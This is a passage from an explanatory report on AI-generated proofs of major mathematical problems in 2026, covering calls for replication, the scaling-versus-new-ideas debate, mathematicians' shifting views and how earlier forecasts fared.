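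Engadget reported that OpenAI had not released the October prompts, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for ten of the proofs. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an instruction that told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". This wording might matter, since a model may stop early if it predicts failure, but OpenAI would have to publish a comparison with a neutral prompt to show how much.

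### Calls for replication

Andrew Sutherland called for a replication, which would require OpenAI to release the model. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped set up in September urged a less demanding step, that AI companies publish results promptly and disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

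The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI had already said that the group would not advise it on the pace of its own mathematical work, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

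OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* noted that the company gave no date. OpenAI has also promised better citations and clearer writing in future papers. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, many mathematicians were still critical of the laboratories' secrecy, and Hindustan Times reported that they did not feel the laboratories were keeping their promises to be more transparent.

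With access to the model, outsiders could check whether one prompt was enough and how often repeated runs succeed. They would have to use new problems or switch off web access, because the October proofs are now public. To find out why the model was better than its predecessors, they would also need to know how OpenAI trained them all.

People have already informally replicated some results with other models. One of the ten August results was the existence of non-sofic groups, infinite groups that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved this too, in their ordinary chat interfaces. A user he quotes in October said that agents running on released models had solved some of the October problems before OpenAI published them, and asked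 how many needed the internal model.

If these reports are right, some of the 2026 results depended more on someone posing the question to an existing model than on having a better model. The reports are anecdotes, though, and the people who repeated the August result knew that a proof existed, which tells a solver which answer to aim for.

### Computing and algorithms

Outsiders can also estimate how much of the general progress in AI comes from computing power. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model that was weaker at mathematics. If so, more training compute cannot explain the improvement. This counts against the idea that progress requires ever larger training runs, but not against the broader scaling view, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and so uses more test-time compute.

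Researchers measure "algorithmic progress" by how much the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that it falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. To see how much this uncertainty matters, suppose a laboratory also quadruples its training compute in a year. The two factors multiply, so each factor's share of the total gain is proportional to its logarithm.

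| Algorithmic progress in a year | Combined gain | Share due to more computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (none) | 4x | 100% |
| 6x | 24x | 44% |
| 50x | 200x | 26% |

The estimate is therefore compatible with computing being the whole explanation or only about a quarter of it. It also covers AI in general, and research mathematics may differ. Even a large share for algorithms would not establish the new-ideas view, because the measure includes anything that saves computing, such as cleaner data and better training settings, which most people would call engineering.

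*Seed-Prover* reports a cleaner comparison, for a single olympiad problem from 2022. The system needed the equivalent of 64 to 256 attempts to solve it when it could revise its proofs using Lean's error messages, and 8,192 when it could not. Revision therefore reduced the attempts needed by a factor of 32 to 128.

However, how much revision contributes depends on the number of attempts allowed. With 256 attempts, only the version with revision solves the problem, so revision seems essential. With 8,192 attempts, both versions solve it, and revision seems only to reduce the compute needed. There may therefore be no single answer to what percentage of the success came from scale, even for someone who knows every detail of the system.

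### When is a new technique a new idea?

The two sides can also agree on what a laboratory did and still disagree about whether it counts as scaling or a new idea. A supporter of the scaling view can say that a chain of thought is just more text from the same model and that reinforcement learning is decades old, so OpenAI and its rivals applied familiar tools to larger models and paid for more computing.

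A supporter of the new-ideas view can reply that nobody got these results by making GPT-4 bigger. Researchers had to discover that a model could learn to reason from rewards, and then how to reward work that is hard to check. Scepticism inside OpenAI about Wei's technique is some evidence for this view, since colleagues who believed in scale would have had less reason to doubt a plan that only required a larger training run.

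In a 2025 essay, Marcus argued that leading models increasingly depended on symbolic tools, such as programs that run code, to get past the limits of pure language models. OpenAI's olympiad model is a counterexample, at least for contest problems, because it used no tools while working on them. The 2026 proofs that relied on Lean fit his argument better, although Lean existed long before then and only its use by language models is recent.

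The mid-2025 cut-off for known methods settles part of the disagreement, because chain of thought and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards both predate it. But OpenAI also had a technique for hard-to-verify tasks by July 2025, and only the company knew what it was. The 2026 results may therefore have come from scaling a known method if secret methods count as known, or may depend on a new one if only published methods count.

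A second test is whether the older method would have achieved the same result with a feasible increase in computing. Seed-Prover's revision step does not count as a new idea by this test, at least on the 2022 problem, because plain repetition also worked with 32 to 128 times as much computing. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier is a better candidate. Shao and colleagues argue that rewarding final answers does not teach a model to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. If they are right, more training of that kind would not have replaced the verifier, but they did not test this by running a much larger version of the old training.

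This test is useful because the result could go against either side. But only OpenAI and Anthropic have the information needed to apply it to their own models.

### What can be attributed to scale

The clearest evidence for scale comes from giving systems more compute at test time while their parameters stay fixed. Seed-Prover proved 201 of 657 undergraduate contest problems in its lowest-compute setting, and Chen and colleagues raised the total to 331 by giving the unsolved ones more compute. Part of the gain came from a better method, because the larger setting also retries difficult lemmas separately. DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs improved as Shao and colleagues allowed more rounds of revision, up to the seven they tested.

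Extra computing did not always help. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of OpenAI's olympiad team, said the team had spent a lot of computing on the contest's sixth problem, and the model still returned "no answer". Wei thought hard combinatorics problems like that one often need leaps of insight, and that models were better at problems that require many small steps. He also said the Millennium problems were "still very far away", less than 14 months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

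The public record does not show what changed between those two results. OpenAI used far more test-time compute on Navier–Stokes, and it also had a new model. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said in September that this model had solved more than 100 open problems after less than a month of training. A very large training run or a better training method could explain such rapid progress. The same uncertainty applies to the October papers and to the Riemann proof, for which Anthropic has not disclosed its model, the training or the total computing used.

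OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty without publishing its parameters or training method. It could give GPT-6 Astra the same 4,000 problems, with the same prompts and three hours of computing per problem, and report how many it solves and how much more training compute the newer model used. If the newer model did much better with about the same training compute, the likely reason would be a better method or better data. If it used ten times as much, scale would be a plausible explanation, but OpenAI would have to train a model of that size with the older method to confirm it.

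## How expert mathematicians judge the claims

Mathematicians outside OpenAI and Anthropic cannot find out how the companies trained their models, but they can read the proofs and compare them with earlier work. Many changed their minds about AI during 2026, some more than once, so the date of a remark matters almost as much as its content.

### Changes of mind

In September 2024, after trying an OpenAI model on hard problems, Terence Tao compared it to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". In March 2026 he told a conference that current models were "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), published on OpenAI's own website, reports both remarks.

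Tao did not yet expect AI to do research alone. That month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when autonomous AI would make most of the progress in mathematics. Hvylya's *Human-AI Hybrids Will Dominate Math Far Longer Than People Think, Tao Says* reports that he declined to name a year because it would take "additional breakthroughs beyond what we already have". He thought AI could make all the easy observations in an unexplored field and leave the hard parts to human experts. If he meant breakthroughs in how to build AI, he was taking the view that AI needs new ideas.

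By August, Tao had put the question aside. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) asked readers to assume that AI would soon do a fair share of research tasks, and to work out what mathematicians would then want from research. In October, in *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) criticised an "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems". Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, reported him as saying that he was "on a war footing" and doing very little mathematics. He worried, among other things, that young mathematicians might lose years of work to the laboratories' rush for results.

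Daniel Litt's views also changed considerably. In July 2025, in remarks Willison reposted, he said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as the likely obstacles to research by AI, but said some might soon disappear. In early 2026, after the first round of First Proof, he thought it very likely that "this technology is bigger than the computer", according to Quanta Magazine.

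In May Litt was still fairly unimpressed by what AI had achieved, but he thought the sceptics were wrong about its potential. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, quotes him as saying that nobody knows what makes people good at mathematics, and that it is unclear whether humans have some "secret sauce". If they don't, AI may not need one either. But Litt was also puzzled that systems with superhuman knowledge and strong reasoning were not already making big discoveries. The lack of such discoveries favoured the new-ideas view at the time, but this argument became much weaker in the autumn.

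Two of the four Fields Medallists of July 2026 had opposite expectations of AI. Jacob Tsimerman was confident that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Yu Deng of the University of Chicago expected AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. Both spoke at that month's International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. Understanding AI gathered the views of more than 20 mathematicians there for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and many held views close to Deng's.

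Opinion moved further towards Tsimerman's view in the autumn. In August, Schneier had argued that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". On 5 October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that leading language models had become able to do mathematical research that year. On 27 November, Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that people would remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans. These are the views of people who chose to speak or whom reporters chose to ask. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which surveys such statements, warns that its sample is not an estimate of what mathematicians in general think.

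### Who has ties to a laboratory

Some of the most confident forecasters work for AI companies. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is only a matter of time before AI contributes at the level of the greatest mathematicians. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind hopes that AI and mathematicians can jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030. Tsimerman announced at a press conference for the new prizewinners that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

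Pavel Etingof of MIT has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, and says he held his views before taking the job. Martin Hairer sits on OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians, but he also signed a statement criticising the AI companies. Tao, Gowers, Litt, Maynard and Buzzard work at universities, though OpenAI asked Litt to check the unit distance proof.

A salary gives people a reason to be optimistic about their employer's product. Staff have also seen unreleased models, so they may know more. Tsimerman's opinion may have led him to his job rather than the other way around, since he says he wants to use the publicity from his medal to draw people into AI safety.

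### Theory-building and the right question

Several mathematicians at the congress thought AI would not be good at theory-building. Deng predicted that people would supply "new theories, new ideas, new frameworks" and that AI would handle technical details. As AI improved, he added, mathematicians would redefine which details were technical. Jordan Ellenberg similarly predicted in a 2014 book that people would reclassify whatever machines could do as "computation". This may well describe how the profession will adapt, but it is hard to test, because mathematicians can call any success by AI technical after the fact.

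Tsimerman replied that people had once said AI might talk but would never do mathematics, and later that it might win contests but would never do research. Those earlier sceptics were wrong, but a real barrier could still exist. Theory-building could be one, since Lean cannot reject a definition for being useless. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought that summer that the evidence was consistent with both continued progress and a limit on AI's ability to produce new ideas.

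David Manderscheid of the University of Tennessee believes that today's AI could have sped up the development of compressed sensing, which reduces the number of measurements an MRI scan needs, but that it could not have come up with the right questions. He gave this example in November, in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*. MRI scans once required a patient to lie still for half an hour or more. A small group that included Tao developed compressed sensing in the mid-2000s. If an image is described by n numbers, and only k of them matter in a suitable description, then roughly k log(n/k) well-chosen measurements are enough, up to a constant factor, instead of about n. Somebody had to suspect that so few measurements might suffice before anyone could try to prove it.

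Manderscheid may be right, but nobody can check this with an ordinary model, because every current model was trained on texts about compressed sensing. A laboratory could train a model only on texts from before 2004, give it the scanner problem and see what questions it generates. The August work on the zeta zeros is slight evidence against his view, since a subagent changed the question it was working on, but that change was much smaller than the one behind compressed sensing.

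Levent Alpöge himself thinks the right concepts are still missing. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as saying that "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment". By his account, then, the Riemann proof solved a problem without supplying the theory that would make the solution natural.

### Four tests of a new idea

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) distinguishes three ways a proof can settle a major conjecture: a new conceptual idea, a powerful extension of existing methods, or a previously infeasible computation. Mathematicians have no agreed procedure for telling these apart. In their comments on the proofs of 2026, they mostly ask whether the idea is already in the literature, whether specialists expected it, whether someone can state it briefly, and whether others reuse it.

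| Proof | In the literature? | Expected? | Brief to state? | Reused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Ingredients yes, combination no | No, most experts believed the opposite | Yes, in a few hints | Yes, within about a week |
| Two thirds of zeta zeros | Prime calculation yes, new inequality no | Result yes, method apparently not | Yes | Partly, by a different route |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Strategy yes, final step no | Breakdown yes, date disputed | Not from the paper | Unclear |
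| Riemann hypothesis | Nobody can say yet | Truth yes, date no | Perhaps | Yes, within ten days |

A literature search might find nothing new in any single ingredient of GPT's proof of Erdős problem 1196, but its approach surprised the people who knew the problem best. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. People who had tried it began by translating it into probability. GPT worked with the whole numbers directly, though Tao noticed that its proof implicitly linked them to probability. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared GPT's approach to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

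Experts can also mean different things when they say they expected a result. Hairer told NPR that "everyone agreed" Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to fall, but he said so two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Diego Córdoba, who had co-developed the method behind the proof, told Scientific American that he was "a little bit in shock". Ellenberg wrote on Quomodocumque that over the years he had heard many specialists call a breakdown the right way to bet. Many experts therefore expected the answer, but they disagreed about how close a proof was. Their opinions on either question don't settle whether the last step needed a new idea.

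A short description can make a proof look more original or less so. Many mathematicians admire an idea that fits in a sentence, but Gowers argued that the unit distance proof was easier to find because a few hints would have been enough to lead someone to it. Both judgements can be right, since an idea can be new without being hard to find. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge gave one line about the length of a chain of theta lifts, which he said would make colleagues "fall out of their chairs". Experts cannot tell whether that line describes the proof's main idea until they understand the proof.

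Reuse is harder to fake, but it takes time. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula with roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then found a framework that explains which equations such formulas can solve. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework became fundamental throughout mathematics. Galois's main work appeared in print only in 1846, 14 years after his death, so anyone judging it by its reuse in the first few weeks would have missed its importance.

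AI also lets people reuse a method without understanding it. Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, the company Axiom extended his method to the zeta functions of whole families of number fields, though its result still depends on three published theorems, according to McBurnett. Mathematicians used to take an extension as a sign that somebody had understood the idea, but an AI system may be able to adapt the Lean code even when the people running it do not follow the argument.

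Mathematicians' comparisons with games reflect the same disagreement. Tristan Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Deep Blue won by searching more chess positions than a person could, so his comparison is about strength. Yates thought the Riemann proof might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, referring to a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 that Go experts first found strange and then admired as creative. That comparison is about originality, for which there was much less evidence in late November.

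### Understanding as a separate standard

People may learn nothing from a correct proof with a new idea if they cannot follow it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long, and two weeks after its release James Maynard said it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine or how the idea might apply elsewhere. He thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting. Neither was saying the proof was wrong. In November Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

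Tao's August essay explains why this matters by starting from a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and asking how it could go wrong. The answers lead to a process with five stages:

1. Proof generation produces a claimed solution. On its own, this goal rewards people for false proofs.
2. Verification removes the false proofs, but can leave true ones that nobody understands.
3. Exposition turns a proof into something that other mathematicians can read.
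4. Publication, with human editors and referees, helps the community to digest the result, accept it and use it.
5. Canonicalization puts it into textbooks in its natural form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

These goals used to advance together, because people who solved a hard problem usually developed techniques and trained students along the way. Tao fears that AI will separate them. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If laboratories compete over the number of solved problems, that number will become an increasingly poor measure of the health of mathematics.

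The stages can happen out of order. The Riemann proof passed verification with no exposition, and Tao ranked it the least "digested" of the three results announced on 20 November.

Polished writing isn't enough either, because it can hide where a proof is difficult. Tao recalls struggling in his youth through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and learning from them how Bourgain thought. An awkward passage or an unusually careful lemma can show readers where the difficulty lies. AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. A later model could instead make every step look equally easy.

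*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that Tao's stages describe what happens to a piece of mathematics once it exists as a claim, and treat how somebody came to think of the claim as part of "problem-solving". Tao does say that theory-building needs a separate analysis, but two systems could do equally well at all five stages even if only one of them had chosen its own questions.

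### Statements and meetings

Mathematicians have also worked together to defend understanding. According to TNW (2026), a 17-member group spent eight months drafting the Leiden Declaration, which had 37 signatories on its first day. Harris (2026), who helped draft it, wrote in June in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

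Responses to the Navier–Stokes announcement came faster. On 10 September, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and stressed that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. A day later, 25 Fields medallists, including Maynard and Hairer, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

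On 29 October, Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford held a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London. Green opened it by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat" (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, 2026). However, Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found that responses on mathematicians' blogs were generally positive, even though everyone expected daily working life to change.

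The signatories were mostly objecting to how companies behave and what they value, so their objections are not strong evidence about whether AI needs new ideas. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026), by a philosopher who works at DeepMind, helps to separate these questions. It contrasts a "checklist" model, in which progress means proving designated major problems, with an open-ended model in which progress also depends on human purposes and experience. On the checklist model, the Riemann proof is one of the greatest advances ever. At the opposite extreme, Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which would be a great achievement but not mountaineering (quoted in The Week, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

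Supporters of the scaling view can accept that research includes understanding. They would then have to argue that scale is enough for explanation as well as proof, and people can test whether AI systems get better at explaining.

### Can AI do the explaining?

Much of the early work on explaining the Riemann proof used AI. McBurnett, who downloaded and checked OpenAI's Lean proofs in October but does not claim to understand them, lists what people had done by 30 November:

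- Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the 17 million lines of Lean in about 300,000 and added a reading guide.
- Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page exposition, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter proof.
- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account with Claude, which states exactly which steps it still takes on trust.
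- Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the argument to the code.

About 90 people and their coding agents also examined Alessandro Masullo's rival proof, written without AI. They translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This kind of analysis is useful because readers can see exactly where the difficulty lies.

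The work on Alpöge's proof is good evidence that AI can shorten and reorganise a proof quickly, but weaker evidence of understanding. A Lean proof can become 58 times shorter because the first version was repetitive, without the main idea becoming any clearer. An AI-written exposition may also describe a different argument from the one in the code, as happened with Navier–Stokes. In early December the proof still failed Tao's test, which requires that someone can give a talk about it and take questions.

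Etingof and Gerovitch are hopeful about the longer term, and imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-made mathematics for people to interpret. Litt describes a similar library, with a proof of every theorem and guides to explain each one, and thinks mathematicians would immediately start asking it questions. Gowers fears that the literature could grow enormously while "no corresponding community of human experts" shares an understanding of it. The disagreement is partly about whether people would still study the mathematics, since better explanations would help only if enough mathematicians still had the time, jobs and motivation to study them.

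### How the forecasts turned out

Most forecasts of what AI would achieve in mathematics were too slow, including some from inside the laboratories.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tao: AI could help to formalise new papers within about five years | Around FrontierMath's launch in 2024 | Happened within about two years |
| Litt: even-odds bet against a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 | December 2024 | Lost with six weeks to spare |
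| Luong: proofs of ten pages soon, with 100 pages still out of reach | May 2026 | OpenAI published a 166-page proof in September |
| Tao: "very, very close" to a verified major result that nobody can explain | July 2026 | The Riemann proof, four months later |
| Tao: Riemann hypothesis "maybe 2050" | Mid-October 2026 | About 24 years too late |
| Superforecasters: 10 per cent chance of another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | 2026 | Lean-checked proof in November, with no prize decision |

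The mathematicians whose views Epoch AI collected around the launch of FrontierMath predicted the direction of AI progress better than its speed. Tao thought full automation of research might be possible within a decade, but only with something like a "Manhattan project". Borcherds said AI was already close to being able to formalise much of human mathematics, which proved right. Gowers expected AI to apply techniques that are routine for specialists in one field but unfamiliar to everyone else, which fairly describes several results from 2026.

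Litt's lost bet was at even odds, which were good for anyone who put the chance of a proof below 50 per cent. He may have put it far lower, so the bet is weak evidence of what he believed. He has another bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI will not by 2030 autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. Litt gave odds of three to one, which favour him only if the chance that AI succeeds is below 25 per cent. In early 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose. That bet is still open, and it is more relevant to research than the Riemann bet because it concerns the quality of whole papers.

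Understanding AI reported that the superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, gave their 10 per cent in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. One common way to score a forecast is the squared error, which here is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. But events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so a single miss does not prove that the forecasters were careless. Several misses in the same direction are more worrying, although they are not independent, since one unexpectedly strong model could have caused most of them.

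AI did no better at forecasting its own progress. Mowshowitz reports that Claude gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05 per cent chance within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". In a July post, one social media user correctly predicted the date the Lean community certified the proof, 21 November 2026. The same post predicted that Gödel's theorem would be disproved the following February, so the correct date was probably luck.

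### What the misses imply about judgements of novelty

Experts whose forecasts of when AI would prove a theorem were wrong by decades can still be reliable about whether an argument is in the literature. Judging whether a finished proof contains a new idea mainly requires knowing the subject, while forecasting the date requires knowing what unreleased models can do and how much computing power a company will use on the problem.

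Tao also said in October that the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI". Only the date in his remark has clearly failed, although Mowshowitz quotes the remark from a list of failed predictions. Without details of how Anthropic trained the model Alpöge used, outsiders cannot tell whether it depended on an advance in method.

The misses weaken one common argument for novelty, that 167 years of failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis were a sign that a proof needed radically new mathematics. A problem can also stay unsolved because its solution combines more existing mathematics than one person can master. Until experts understand the proof, the speed with which it was found is consistent with either explanation.

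Claims that AI cannot build theories or ask good questions also deserve more caution, because experts have a poor record of forecasting AI. Experts can report from experience that current models do these things badly, but saying that later models will not do them is another forecast.

Experts could make their judgements of novelty easier to check by recording in advance what they think a proof will require. If they judge only afterwards, they may underrate a new step because it looks obvious in hindsight, or overrate a familiar one because the result surprised them. Tao made such a record in March, when he predicted that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require new mathematics or a new connection between areas. Once number theorists have understood the proof, they can compare it with his prediction.
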